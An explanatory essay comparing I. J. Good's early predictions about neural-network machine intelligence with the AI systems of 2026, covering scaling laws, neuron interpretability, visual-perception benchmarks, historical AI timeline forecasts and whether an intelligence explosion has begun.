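The idea behind the guess, that builders can make up for a lack of ingenuity with size, has done better. Researchers have found that a language model's error falls in a regular way as the model and its training text grow, and they call such regularities scaling laws. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this one in 2022:

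average error = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training text. The first term is the part of the error that no amount of size or text would remove, since nobody can predict exactly what a writer will put next. DeepMind trained two models with about the same amount of computation:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Error from limited size | Error from limited text | Total |
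|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

Chinchilla outperformed Gopher with a quarter of the parameters because it was trained on more text. Good's trade-off between size and ingenuity therefore left out the amount of training data. Ten thousand times as many components, the ratio in his example, would reduce the error from limited size by a factor of about 23 but would not reduce the error from limited text.

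Ingenuity has remained valuable too. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that, because of better methods, the computation needed to predict text with a given accuracy had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, nine years of better methods have about the same effect as making the machine ten thousand times as powerful. Good was right that ingenuity and computing power can replace each other to some extent, but developers have needed a great deal of both.

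### Working in parallel

Good's figures implied that matching the cortex would take about five million computers, each doing a billion additions a second. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, does about 10^15 multiplications and additions a second, so about ten would be enough. Laboratories train their models on many thousands of chips together. The H100 runs at somewhat less than two billion pulses a second, hardly faster than the computers Good had in mind. Nearly all of the gain comes from doing more than half a million operations in each pulse.

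That is good evidence for Good's view that the machine would have to be ultraparallel, but the machines are parallel in a different way. No chip has a separate part for each neuron. Instead, a chip's arithmetic units work through one group of neurons after another, and a layer can't be computed until the results of the layer below are ready. Von Neumann had pointed out that some calculations must be done in order. Generating a language model's answer is one of them, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

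Good also thought it wasteful to leave most of a machine's components idle, but many developers now do so on purpose. In a "mixture of experts" model, each layer contains many separate blocks of neurons, and each token passes through only a few of them. The unused parameters take up memory but no computing time, so a model can have trillions of parameters without needing trillions of multiplications for every token.

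### Language and meaning

Good thought a machine could not be ultraintelligent without a command of ordinary language, and that a neural network might acquire this command before anyone had solved the problems of meaning. He was right on both points as far as language models go. Nobody designed a canonical language for them. Emmanuel Ameisen, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, said in O'Reilly's *Generative AI in the Real World* that language models are not written like a program but "almost grown", and that even the people who train them do not know at first how they work.

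The way a network arranges its concepts shows some of what it has learned. Words with related meanings tend to have similar lists of numbers. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* describes how the days of the week and the months of the year form loops, while the years of history lie along a smooth curve. The networks learned this order from the way people write about dates.

Good defined the meaning of a statement by how much it changes the probabilities of a person's next thoughts. The definition was hardly usable for a brain, because nobody could measure those probabilities. An experimenter can read off a language model's probability for every possible next token after "the ice is thin" and again after "the ice is not thin". The next token is not the next thought, but the two are closer than they seem. Ameisen reported that a model is often already preparing words that it will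 produce several tokens later.

Another of Good's ideas about language fits the transformer even better. He described understanding speech as a series of reconstructions, from sounds to words and from words to meanings. A listener who settles each question at once loses information, so Good wanted the machine to carry several possibilities forward with their probabilities. If a sound is 60 per cent likely to be "fare" and 40 per cent likely to be "fair", a machine that keeps only "fare" cannot recover "fair" when the next words are "and square". The layers of a transformer pass on graded numbers of this kind, and the program makes a definite choice only at the end, when it picks a token.

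That choice does lose information. A model that needs more steps than it has layers writes its intermediate results as text and reads them back. Astral Codex Ten calls this a bottleneck because the network has to squeeze thousands of numbers into words. The alternative is recurrence, which sends the numbers themselves back to the first layer and had arrived by September 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten. Activity in Good's machine would also have gone round in loops. Still, people can read a model's written reasoning, at least in principle, but they do not know how to read the numbers.

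### A computer at the network's call

In 1965 Good wrote that the network might as well have a large computer "at its beck and call", along with a large but fairly slow installation for retrieving information, since neither would add much to the cost. Models of 2026 have both, as they write and run programs and search the web.

The partnership has been especially productive in mathematics. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge and Claude, Anthropic's model, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some easily found ones, lie on a single line. The function is closely connected with how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is written in Lean, as thezvi reported in *AI #196*.

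Lean is a language for writing mathematics so precisely that an ordinary program can check it. A proof in Lean contains the theorem and the steps, and the program accepts it only if every step follows from fixed rules of logic. The checking involves no judgement or learning. In 1958 Good wanted the computer to do the parts of thinking that people had completely analysed. Checking a formal proof is one of those parts, but finding the proof is not, and the network does that. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the conjecture they had in mind, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

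The checker also lets a network revise its own work safely. According to thezvi, Anthropic later used Claude to cut the proof of the Riemann hypothesis from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000. Nobody could compare the two proofs line by line, but this isn't necessary because Lean can check the shorter one from the beginning.

### What a single neuron does

Good expected memory to be distributed, with each word stored in a random set of neurons, like the holes for an index term on a punched card. Until recently, most researchers who studied the insides of neural networks believed something similar. A network can represent far more concepts with combinations of neurons than with a separate neuron for each. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, the first and second neurons firing together might mean a cat, the first and third a chair, and the second and third bread. With 10,000 neurons there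 are about 50 million such pairs.

The best-known evidence was a neuron in the image network InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers called the general explanation superposition, meaning that a network with too few neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts because those concepts rarely occur together. An observer would then learn very little from an individual neuron, and a 2023 OpenAI project interpreted only 1.7 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL.

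Nick Cammarata had led that project. In October 2026, while at the interpretability company Goodfire, he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition had been the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. He looked again at the images that activate the neuron that responds to both cats and cars, and concluded that it detects V shapes. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and the faces of foxes, and rounded shapes lower its activation. In his view, a neuron starts by detecting one thing and comes to detect related things. For example, one neuron in a language model that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

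Cammarata estimated that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90 per cent of neurons have one main job and about 7 per cent have two related ones. Researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. Cammarata counted a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. His figures come from a preliminary audit, and he called the essay a working hypothesis. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, warned against reading the 90 per cent figure as a jump from 1.7 per cent, because the two numbers measure different things. For GPT-2 XL itself, Cammarata now estimates that about 70 per cent of neurons have one main meaning, based on a random sample of 500.

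Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thought the essay defined a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still looked like mixtures. This matters because an imaginative enough observer can find something in common between almost any two things. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay. They asked whether a short description of a neuron lets somebody predict when it will fire, and found that neurons are predictable in this sense.

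Separate work at Anthropic also counts against arbitrary mixing. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. They tested their explanations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in a model called Llama fires on text about both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and John the Evangelist, which looks like a strange mixture, but it adds the name "John" in both cases.

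Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, and that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Good's expectation that many neurons would store each memory therefore holds. His expectation that one neuron would serve many memories also holds, since the "John" neuron serves at least two. But the punched cards were a poor model, because neurons are not shared at random. Good's own rule that associated words share subassemblies is closer to what Shone and Dunlap found.

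In 1962 Good expected reinforcement to produce decisions whose logic the designers did not fully understand. Readable neurons reduce this problem but do not remove it. Nanda also objects that even a complete list of what the neurons do may not explain the network, because a neuron for pointed objects, harmless on its own, could form part of a dangerous plan in combination with one for socks.

### Radio, random steps and the cortex

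Good suggested connecting artificial neurons with tiny radio transmitters because he could not see how to wire billions of them together. He also mentioned that somebody might build small parts out of DNA. Neither was necessary for language models, in which a neuron's activity is a number in a chip's memory and a connection is another number by which the chip multiplies it. Turing had seen in the 1940s that a computer could simulate a changing network without being rewired, and nearly everyone who builds large networks now simulates them on computers in this way.

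Connections in the machines of 2026 also change differently from how Good proposed. In his theory, they change in random steps that depend on how active a synapse is, not on whether the network made a mistake. Gradient descent calculates which direction each connection should move to reduce the error. It does this for all connections in one backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation as the prediction. Testing the connections one by one would take a separate prediction for each, or trillions in a large model.

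Good wanted the steps to be rare so that new experience would not overwrite the old too quickly. Small changes serve the same purpose. A 1 per cent chance of a step of 0.1 moves a connection by 0.001 on average, and gradient descent can move it by 0.001 directly. Random steps have returned in a minor role, to round changes whose direction the gradient determines. Engineers sometimes save memory by storing numbers with only a few possible values. If a connection can be 0.5 or 0.6 and should rise by 0.02 from 0.5, the computer moves it to 0.6 with a probability of 0.2 and otherwise leaves it at 0.5.

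Good thought man would probably build the machine "in his own image", and he took most of his theory from the cortex. The transformer takes little from the brain except its artificial neurons. These do not tire, no central control regulates their activity, and their wiring is regular instead of random, with each neuron in a block connected to every number in the list it receives. Both designs do involve competition. In Good's theory, an active assembly suppresses competing assemblies. In a transformer, the token probabilities must add up to 1, so raising one token's probability lowers the combined probability of the others.

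Good's account of short-term memory has no counterpart in the machines of 2026. In his account, someone reciting pi would lose the trace of the first 5 in 159265 on reaching the second 5. A transformer keeps a separate record of every token in the text, including its position, so the two 5s remain distinct while the text is in use.

### Text instead of a childhood

Good expected the machine, like a child, to have senses and some means of acting, and to learn from demonstrations and reinforcement before it learned language. Language models learn in almost the opposite order, starting with text and then learning from demonstrations and rewards. Many models now also accept images, but none of the leading ones was trained from the start in a robot's body.

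Language models need far more language than a child does. By a common estimate, a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, whereas Chinchilla's training text had 1.4 trillion tokens, about 14,000 times as many. The human brain is still much better at learning from limited experience, so the cortex might have been worth copying in this respect. Turing's hopes for automatic teaching came closer to present practice. Much of the reinforcement now comes from programs that check the models' answers, and developers look at the results from time to time, as his "inspector of schools" would have done.

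Good thought that most of the work would go into building a machine as intelligent as a small lizard, or in his later version an ape, and that the rest would be comparatively easy. If he was right, a machine that can settle famous conjectures should see easily. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy in *Humanity's First Exam* (2026). One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

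The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. The questions come in families of four close variants, and the average for these five models fell to 85.8 per cent when they had to answer every variant correctly on every try. Some fall is inevitable, because a model that is right 97 per cent of the time will get four independent tries right only 89 per cent of the time. But the mistakes were concentrated in visual perception, which accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less there than on questions about text and symbols.

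Two other tests from autumn 2026 found the same weakness. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) examined 8,573 failed answers to questions about images and attributed 53 per cent of them to perception, 41 per cent to inferences about what an image implies without showing it, and only 5 per cent to abstract reasoning. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), eight models each tried 2,876 visual tasks three times, and 461 of the tasks were never solved by any of the eight. GPT-6 Astra, which was added later, ranked first outright in 11 of the 21 abilities tested but was behind another model in perceiving colour.

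These tests do not measure the intelligence of a lizard, since they include tasks such as reading a neon sign, which a lizard cannot do. Kelly and colleagues also deliberately started from questions that at least one model had got wrong, and Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the exam within six months. The results still show that Good had the order wrong. Models were still miscounting mugs when they proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades. They could skip the animal stage because they learned from text by people who had already been through it and had written down much of what they knew about the world.

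### Good's reasons and Rosenblatt's method

Good expected the right kind of machine, but only some of his reasons were sound. His argument from the brain's speed and size was reasonable, and parallel hardware proved essential. His argument about storing 450 million pairs of words was weaker, because at eight bits each they take up 450 megabytes. That fits easily on a phone, and a conventional computer can look up any pair immediately.

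Good's remark that a network promised more flexibility with larger groups of words was a much better prediction, though he called it only intuitive. A vocabulary of 30,000 words allows more than 10^22 sequences of five, so no table can hold them all, and most never occur in any text. Good saw that estimating the probabilities of events that have never occurred was one of the main difficulties, and that it mattered for intelligence. A neural network can handle "ferry fare" even if the phrase never appeared in its training text, because it represents ferries and buses in similar ways. Good had hoped his clumps of words would do something similar.

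Good had worked on the same problem as a statistician. In 1953 he published a method, which he credited to Turing, for estimating how likely the next observation is to be something new. If a sample of N words contains n words that occur exactly once, the probability that the next word is not in the sample is about n/N. With 10,000 words, 500 of which occur once, it is about 5 per cent. Engineers later used this method in language models made from tables of word sequences, which neural networks have since replaced. Good therefore contributed to the prediction of text through his statistics, not his theory of the brain.

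The training of present models comes from Rosenblatt's side of the field. The rule for the last layer of a language model is almost the same as his error-correction rule:

change = η · (t − p) · a

where t is the correct value for a token (1 or 0), p is the probability the network gave it, a is the activity at the sending end and η is the learning rate. The only real difference is that p can be any number between 0 and 1, where Rosenblatt's machine could answer only 0 or 1. Backpropagation extends the rule to the earlier layers, which Rosenblatt had tried to do in 1962 without much success. Other people contributed too, including the control engineers and the researchers on reinforcement. None of the steps in a transformer's training depends on cell assemblies or subassemblies.

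Good made the better forecast. Rosenblatt made no such forecast but worked on the better method, a rule for correcting a network's mistakes. This was more useful than Good's theory of how a network might think, because the rule could produce a network without anyone having a theory of how that network worked.

### How far the symbolic school was right

Present systems also use many ideas from the symbolic approach. Lean and the programs that models write and run apply explicit rules to symbols. When a model works on a hard problem, it writes out subgoals, tries an approach and backtracks when that fails, much as the Logic Theorist and the General Problem Solver did. Some critics of neural networks have long expected them to need such help. Marcus wrote in *Breaking news* (2024) that neural networks have trouble generalising beyond their training examples, which limits their ability to reason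 and plan reliably, and that making them larger would never be enough.

The symbolic school can claim even more under Newell and Simon's definition, which requires stable expressions that can stand for objects or processes. The activity inside a network may not meet this requirement, but a model's written reasoning clearly does, since the words remain available for the model to read and some of them are programs that a computer then runs. On this view, neural networks became good at reasoning only when developers let them work with symbols.

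The symbolic school expected people to supply the knowledge, and Minsky expected programs built this way to stay ahead of brain-like systems. In the systems of 2026, however, the network learned how to choose a subgoal and recognise a promising line of proof, without programmers writing the rules. Lean existed for years without settling any famous conjecture by itself, because it can check a proof but has very little ability to find a difficult one. A proof of an open conjecture cannot have been among the training examples, so Marcus's limit, wherever it lies, is further from those examples than he suggested.

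The reply is more convincing about where models' knowledge comes from than about the form their reasoning takes. Written symbols have so far been essential to the hardest work that models do. The symbolic school deserves credit for insisting on them, although Good also wanted a network and a computer to work together. With recurrence, models may come to do most of their reasoning in lists of numbers that never become words. Symbols would then remain mainly in the tools that models use.

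## The predicted dates compared with what happened

Good was roughly right about the kind of machine but wrong about when it would arrive. Between 1958 and 1970 he made four forecasts with specific dates, all of which have passed without an ultraintelligent machine. The symbolic school's predicted dates were no more accurate.

| Forecast | What would exist | By when | Condition or hedge | Outcome |
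|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | A machine that fools 30 per cent of questioners for five minutes | About 2000 | Storage of about 10^9 binary digits | 14 to 25 years late |
| Good, 1958 | A "really useful" artificial brain | 1972 to 1988 | If within 100 years at all | Over 30 years late |
| Simon, 1960 | Machines able to do any work a person can do | 1980 | None | Not met by 2026 |
| Minsky, 1961 | Machines that surpass people in general intelligence | "Within our lifetime" | "May" | Not met when he died in 2016 |
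| Good, 1962 | A machine at the level of "the baby Newton and better", and an explosion | 1978 | "For what it is worth" | Not met by 2026 |
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | 2000 | "More probable than not" | Not met by 2026 |
| Minsky, 1967 | Artificial intelligence "substantially solved" | "Within a generation" | None | Not met by the late 1990s |
| Minsky, as quoted by *Life*, 1970 | A machine with average human intelligence | 1973 to 1978 | Minsky denied saying it | Not met |
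| Good, 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | 1984 to 2004 | "c. 1994 ± 10" | Not met by 2026 |

### Good's four forecasts

In his IBM lecture of December 1958, Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or about 13 to 30 years. The guess applied only if people developed such a brain within the next 100 years, which he thought more likely than not.

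Good's 1962 essay gave the date as 1978, exactly 20 years after the 1958 lecture, so he had apparently kept his central guess. The 1962 target sounds far more ambitious because it includes the intelligence explosion, but Good had already expected the explosion at nearly the same time as the first really useful mechanical brain. He said in 1958 that no such brain would be really useful until it was close to the critical size.

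In the 1962 essay, Good also estimated the cost at $10^(8.7 ± 1.0), as Luke Muehlhauser transcribes it (Muehlhauser, 2016). That is about $500 million, with a range from $50 million to $5 billion. Good said his estimate was so high because the cortex has some ten billion neurons. His central figure works out to five cents per neuron, whereas three years later he allowed ten dollars. The estimate can't be checked until someone builds the machine. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that training the language model GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, or about $10 million in 1962 money, but GPT-4 fell far short of the machine Good had in mind.

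By 1965 Good was more cautious. He offered no blueprint, and expected that many people would have "talked big" and others "built small" before the machine reached the drawing board. In 1970 he moved his central date to 1994, 16 years later than the date in his 1962 essay.

The 1965 forecast is the hardest to call a plain mistake, because Good stated it as a probability. If "more probable than not" meant 60 per cent, he should have expected such forecasts to be wrong four times in ten. The 1958 forecast was partly right, because a really useful artificial brain did arrive within a century. If the first was ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022, it came 34 years after the end of his range.

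### Turing's fifty years

Turing's target in 1950 was much more modest. He expected that in about fifty years a computer could play the imitation game so well that an average questioner would have at most a 70 per cent chance of identifying it after five minutes. He also showed how much work this might take. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so 60 people working for 50 years could produce

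60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000 ≈ 1.1 × 10^9 digits

In 1950, Turing estimated that about sixty programmers, each writing a thousand digits a day, could produce the program in fifty years if none of their work was thrown away. That comes to about a billion digits, roughly the storage he thought necessary. He wanted a faster method, which was one reason he proposed a "child machine" that could be taught.

Turing was right about storage. A billion binary digits is 125 megabytes, and ordinary computers had about that much memory in 2000. But no program of the time could play the imitation game as well as he predicted. In 2014 a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy convinced a third of the judges at an event in London that it was human, helped by the allowances people make for a child writing in a foreign language. Much stronger evidence came in 2025, when Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen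 of the University of California, San Diego, had people talk to a person and a machine for five minutes each. The questioners took GPT-4.5, which was told to play a particular character, for the human 73 per cent of the time.

In a 1952 BBC discussion, Turing said it would be at least 100 years before a machine stood a chance at a harder version of the imitation game, in which no questions were barred.

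### What Simon and Minsky meant

Simon's forecast that machines would be able to do any work a person can do appears in his 1965 book, but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960, which puts its deadline at 1980. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant machines with full human-level intelligence. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and dealing with customers face to face.

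However, people can have a comparative advantage without being better than machines at anything. Suppose a machine can do a firm's accounts for a hundredth of what a clerk costs and drive a digger for half of what a driver costs. A firm with only a few machines would still use them for the accounts and employ a driver. Simon distinguished what machines could do technologically from what they could do profitably, and he made no exceptions to the technological claim.

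The forecast attributed to Minsky in 1970 is less reliable. In *Life* magazine, the journalist Brad Darrach quoted him as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. The machine would then educate itself, reach genius level within months, and have "incalculable" powers a few months later. This sequence is much like Good's intelligence explosion.

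Minsky denied the quotation at once and later called it made up. There are good reasons to believe him. Bertram Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said many of its quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach also called Alan Turing "Ronald", and wrote that the robot Shakey could explore the moon for months, when it could barely make it down a straight corridor.

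Minsky recalled in the 1990s that he had shared McCarthy's view that an intelligent machine might take from four to four hundred years. But the earliest report Muehlhauser found of Minsky endorsing this range is from 1981, so it does not show what he thought in 1970. His own words from 1967 are better evidence. He was "convinced" that few parts of the intellect would remain beyond machines within a generation, an optimistic prediction that does not depend on Darrach's account.

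### Did either school date better?

Good was almost the only person who expected a neural network to surpass people and also gave dates, so comparing the schools means comparing him with two or three others. Their predicted dates overlap, and all were too early. Good expressed his uncertainty better than Simon did, but he also predicted a more capable machine.

The sceptics' predictions were more accurate. In 1963 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, called the simulation of nerve networks an important line of research "with a long-range future". He expected nothing spectacular from it within a decade or two, unless there was a breakthrough in knowledge of the nervous system. He was right about the delay, though the eventual success did not depend on such a breakthrough. He thought that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. That forecast was easier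 to get right because it named no year, but Shannon also had a specific reason for doubt. He wrote that even with ten billion circuit elements, people would not know how to connect them to simulate a brain.

Hubert Dreyfus predicted in a 1965 RAND Corporation report that the optimism would fade. He saw a pattern in which early success led to bold claims, then to unexpected difficulties and disappointment. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, find his prediction remarkable because he was an outsider. They contrast him with the experts, including McCarthy, Minsky and Shannon, who proposed the 1956 Dartmouth workshop. Their proposal promised a significant advance on problems such as language and abstraction if ten people worked together for a summer.

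Dreyfus also argued that computers could not cope with the ambiguity of human language, but the models of 2026 usually can. Muehlhauser notes that Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one programmed with the symbolic techniques of the time. If his objection is read as being about those techniques, it has held up well.

### What surveys and collections of forecasts show

Most computer scientists were less optimistic than Simon, Minsky and Good. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported a 1972 poll of 67 British and American researchers who worked in or close to machine intelligence. Among other things, it asked when a computing system would show intelligence at the adult human level:

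| Years from 1972 | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| 20 or fewer | 27% |
| 20 to 50 | 32% |
| More than 50 | 42% |

The shares add up to 101 per cent because of rounding. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, counts 63 answers to this question and puts the median at 50 years, or 2022. But the poll seems to have offered only five options, so somebody who expected 35 years may have chosen 50. If the answers in the middle group were spread evenly from 20 to 50 years, the median would be about 42 years, or 2014. Both dates are later than any Good named. Little is known about the poll's method, and according to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, it is unclear whether Michie ran the poll himself.

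In *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973) printed what appears to be the same data, which a later collection of forecasts mistakenly counted as a second survey. Their own study instead asked experts to predict dates for prototypes and commercial versions of particular AI products. They considered machines "still remote" from human thought.

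Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter compiled the later collection for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation concerned with the risks of AI. They found 257 predictions from 1950 to 2012, of which 95 gave dates for human-level AI. Armstrong and colleagues found that more than a third of the dated predictions placed it 15 to 25 years ahead. Good's forecasts of 1958, 1962 and 1970 all fit this pattern, as does Simon's. Experts disagreed about as much as non-experts did, with a standard deviation of 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts, excluding dates after 2100.

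The sample has serious problems. According to its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the research group AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results and repeated forecasts by the same person, and added a few missing forecasts, leaving 65. Muehlhauser found that about 70 per cent of these came from three groups: five forecasts by the earliest AI scientists, 18 by a circle of futurists who knew one another in the 1990s, and 23 from a single series of interviews. The interviews appeared mostly on a website that MIRI had created. Searchers with other contacts might have found quite different forecasts.

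People with exciting expectations are more likely to publish them. AI Impacts found that the dates predicted in public statements were roughly a decade earlier than those in surveys of similar people. This tendency may explain some of the difference between the famous forecasts and the 1972 poll.

Even so, the early forecasters seem to have been unusually hopeful. The median prediction in the cleaned collection put human-level AI 30 years ahead, and all six predictions from before 1980 put it closer than that. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the probability of all six doing so would be (1/2)^6, or 1.6 per cent.

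Armstrong and Sotala also observed that failed predictions look much like all the others, and concluded that recent ones are probably just as unreliable. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* objects that short-range forecasts can be proved wrong sooner, so failed forecasts should be shorter on average than the rest even if people's forecasting habits haven't changed. Suppose that people in 1980, 1990 and 2000 each made three forecasts, for 10, 20 and 30 years ahead. By the end of 2010, all three forecasts from 1980 have failed, along with two from 1990 and one from 2000. The six failed forecasts were for an average of 16.7 years ahead, compared with 20 for all nine. The objection is correct, but a direct comparison by AI Impacts found that forecasts from before and after 2000 were very similar.

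### Why the dates were wrong

Armstrong and colleagues distinguish problems that need only "grind", meaning steady work and resources, from those that need insight. People can often estimate grind fairly well, but nobody can predict when an insight will come. Turing treated machine intelligence as grind in his calculation of 60 programmers for 50 years, and Good did the same with his price per neuron. Armstrong and colleagues' example of a problem whose solution nobody could date was the Riemann hypothesis, which a mathematician working with an AI solved twelve years later.

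Good's dates left out most of the computation. He estimated what it would cost to build a network, but a network must also run a huge number of times while it learns. Training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token. For Chinchilla, with its 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, this gives

6 × 7 × 10^10 × 1.4 × 10^12 ≈ 5.9 × 10^23 operations

Even at their highest possible speeds, the best computers available at Good's dates could not have done this:

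| Computer | Operations per second | Time to train Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Cray-1, a leading supercomputer of 1978 | 1.6 × 10^8 | Over 100 million years |
| ASCI White, the fastest supercomputer of 2000 | 1.2 × 10^13 | About 1,500 years |
| 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips, 2022 | 10^18 | About a week |

Better methods would have reduced these times, but not nearly enough in 1978. The symbolic school made the same mistake. In a 1961 discussion, Minsky said it remained possible that an IBM 704 with more memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, though he doubted it. Muehlhauser cites an estimate that a 2015 Samsung phone was 2.9 million times as fast as a 704.

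Backpropagation, the method used to train neural networks, became popular in 1986, eight years after Good's date of 1978. The transformer architecture appeared in 2017, 17 years after the end of the century.

Good expected a teacher to educate the machine like a child, so he had no reason to think it would need more text than anyone could read. The Brown Corpus, a well-known 1960s collection of English text for computers, contains about a million words. Chinchilla's training text was more than a million times as long.

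Good could choose the right design without knowing any of these quantities, since he only had to judge which was more promising. Both approaches turned out to be much harder than their supporters expected, but his choice could still be correct even if that mistake made every predicted date wrong.

Later experts made the opposite mistake. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, language models improved faster in 2022 and 2023 than most of them had expected.

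### Does any machine of 2026 meet Good's definition?

Muehlhauser (2019) found in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that long-range forecasts are often too vague to score. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine is stricter than most, since the machine must surpass the best people in every intellectual activity.

The machines of 2026 come closest to Good's standard in mathematics. AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis and, in December, disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology. Mathematicians had worked on both problems for decades or longer, so the best systems are at least close to that standard in finding proofs.

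The evidence from physics is more limited. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. The model got the right final answer to 49, at an average cost of less than $3 each. Several of its answers looked wrong at first, but the errors were in the human solutions. A world expert could do a typical problem in about a day or less, so the test shows that the model is much faster and cheaper than experts, but doesn't show that it can solve problems they can't. The problems were also well defined, so the test didn't measure the ability to find questions worth such a calculation, which is much of a physicist's skill.

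The same models still make mistakes, such as miscounting coffee mugs, on pictures that people find easy. Good was so impressed by how babies become familiar with the world that he would be unlikely to excuse these mistakes on the grounds that seeing is not an intellectual activity. No machine of December 2026 is therefore ultraintelligent in his sense, although some far surpass nearly everyone at much of the work he cared about.

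### Has the explosion begun?

An intelligence explosion could begin with a machine that is better than people only at designing AI, and there is direct evidence about how models compare with people at part of that work. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model decided what to try and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent ran the experiments in every case. Compared with the best attempt on each task among 24 human experts, Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently.

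This efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate it grew about tenfold in ten months, so the best model at the start would have been only about a quarter as efficient as the best experts. This is striking because choosing experiments depends on judgement and seemed likely to be among the last parts of research to be automated.

They do not yet amount to an explosion. Eight tasks are a small sample, and choosing experiments is only one part of building a better model. Suppose that experiments take half the time of a project, and that better choices make this half 2.3 times as fast. The whole project then goes

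1 / (0.5 + 0.5 / 2.3) ≈ 1.4

times as fast. Even if the experiments took no time at all, it would only go twice as fast, unless machines also sped up the other half. A comparison between models and people also does not measure whether the improvements will keep coming, as an explosion requires.

Good feared that the intelligence explosion would soon follow the first really useful machine, but the interval has already been longer than he feared. By December 2026 people had been using ChatGPT for four years, and machines had not far surpassed human intelligence in every field.

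Forecasters disagree about how much time remains. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had thought that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published that November, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason. Two weeks later, in a debate on Patel's podcast, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

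The two forecasts answer somewhat different questions, so they conflict less than the dates suggest. Patel's argument depends on how far success in mathematics carries over to AI research. A model can use a proof checker to find out at once whether a proof is correct, but testing an idea for a better model may take a long and expensive experiment. *TasteVal* partly supports Patel's argument because its tasks require experiments, but those experiments are far smaller than training a leading model.

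Both forecasters can measure existing models every few months and see whether progress keeps to the expected rate, whereas Good had to guess the abilities of machines that nobody had built. Patel's first date will be the easiest to check. If the best human AI researchers are still clearly ahead at the end of 2028, it will have been too early.
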